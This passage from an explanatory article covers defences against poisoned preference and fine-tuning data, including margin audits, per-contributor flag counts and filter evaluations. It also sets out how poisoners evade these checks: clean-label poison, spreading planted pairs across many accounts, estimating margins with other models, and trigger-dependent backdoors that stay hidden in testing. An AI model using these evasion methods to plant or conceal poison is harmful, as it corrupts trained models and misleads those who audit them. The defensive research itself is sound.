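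A margin filter helps less when poison with correct labels works almost as well as poison with reversed labels, as it did in Jian and Yang's experiments. The correctly labelled poison took hold within two epochs and redirected a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80%, 67% and 98% of test images in three tasks, compared with 84%, 64% and 99% for reversed labels. Text may offer less room than images for changes that people can't see, but Draganov and colleagues found that covert poison in ordinary fine-tuning text survived all 11 of the data-level defences they tested. Most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the result is weaker evidence about a small number of planted preference pairs.

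A more promising approach is to look for what an attack needs in order to work. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples must push training in a common direction, which may leave traces such as repeated phrases or unusual links between images and text. Their filter ranks examples by six such traces and removes those that several rankings place near the top. Across 19 attack set-ups on image-text data, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, that would mean about 98 correct removals and 535 wrong ones. Such low precision would be a problem for someone reviewing the flagged examples, but losing 5% of the data may be acceptable if nearly all the poison is removed. However, the filter failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it also removed examples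 from data that contained no poison.

### What a defender can do

The most direct protection against contamination is to train the auditing model on pairs from a source that the poisoner can't reach. The model then can't learn the planted preference, so planted pairs that contradict ordinary preferences keep their low margins. But *The Alignment Illusion* used a reward model trained on clean data, and that model still missed most of the poisoned pairs with plausible labels. A defender could also train a second model on the suspect data and look for pairs whose margins are much higher under it than under the trusted model. A large rise shows what the second model learned from the suspect data, but that may be a legitimate subject that the trusted data didn't cover. This method is untested.

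Reviewers usually read only the pairs with the lowest margins, but pairs containing a planted pattern that the model has learned can rank at the top. Reading the top and bottom 1% of UltraFeedback would take in about 1,220 pairs. The top pairs should be read in groups, because each planted pair may look fine alone and the pattern is visible only when it repeats. Reading both ends won't catch poisoned pairs with ordinary margins. In *The Alignment Illusion*, few poisoned pairs had unusually high rewards, and flagging both ends of the ranking did not improve detection.

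Counting flags by contributor can reveal an attack that can't be detected from individual pairs. Suppose each contributor supplies 200 pairs and the audit is as accurate as it was for random flips in UltraFeedback. An honest contributor would have about 23 flagged pairs, give or take 4 or 5, while one who reversed every label would have about 61. That difference is far too large to be chance, even though fewer than a third of the reversed labels were flagged. A poisoner can avoid this check by spreading the pairs over 100 accounts. Each account would then supply two pairs and average 0.6 flags, compared with 0.2 for an honest account of the same size. Honest annotators with unusual preferences also have high counts, so a high count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove poisoning.

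Combining several signals helps only if they fail in different circumstances. Margins from five models trained on the same data will share the same contamination. Near-duplicate responses, phrases concentrated in a few accounts, and arrival dates don't depend on what a model has learned, so they can expose planted pairs with high margins. Records of each pair's source also let a defender remove everything from that source once one of its pairs turns out to be poisoned.

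The defender should also test the trained model, because the aim is to prevent bad behaviour rather than to find every bad pair. Dey and Islam retrained a classifier on the data that each filter kept. Confident Learning, an established method, had a higher AUROC than their own audit on two of four pairs of classes, but on one of those two the attack's success rate was 2.6 times as high after retraining. Dey and Islam also found that catching more poison eventually stopped reducing the attack's success. Tests of behaviour can miss a backdoor, since the model can behave normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Draganov and colleagues' audits of trained models sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

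### What a detection claim should report

A claim that a filter detects poison means little without the false-flag rate at the cut the defender will use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents in retrieval systems, and 12 did not report this rate. They also show that AUROC can be misleading without it. After a superficial change to the poisoned documents, one of their own detectors still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 32% of the poison at a cut that flagged 5% of clean documents. At the cut it was designed to use, it missed 98.6%, up from none before the change.

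The defender must also choose the cut without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. SPECTRE, a defence that Dey and Islam reproduced, normally sets its cut from the number of poisoned examples. When they used a cut that didn't need that number, SPECTRE stopped one attack but deleted 20% of every class. An audit using the public image model deleted 6%, with higher accuracy and lower attack success. For a margin audit, the evaluator should fix the cut using clean pairs, then test it at several poison shares, including zero. Adjusting the cut or reversing the ranking after seeing the poison would fit the filter to that attack.

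A test against fixed poison shows only how the filter performs against an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. Dey and Islam gave an attacker their scoring code, and the kind of audit that had done best against fixed poison was the first to fail. When Kumar and Sahaym did the same with their detector, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past it. Keeping the auditing model secret would probably not protect a margin audit for long. Ko and colleagues found that filtering with models from different families keeps mostly the same pairs, so a poisoner could estimate the margins with a different model.

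An evaluation of a margin audit should therefore give the adaptive poisoner the method, the cutoff and a similar auditing model, then measure how many planted pairs the attack needs with and without the filter. If the number rises from 200 to 260, the filter adds little protection. If it rises to 10,000, the poisoner has to supply so much data that checks on contributors are much more likely to expose the attack.
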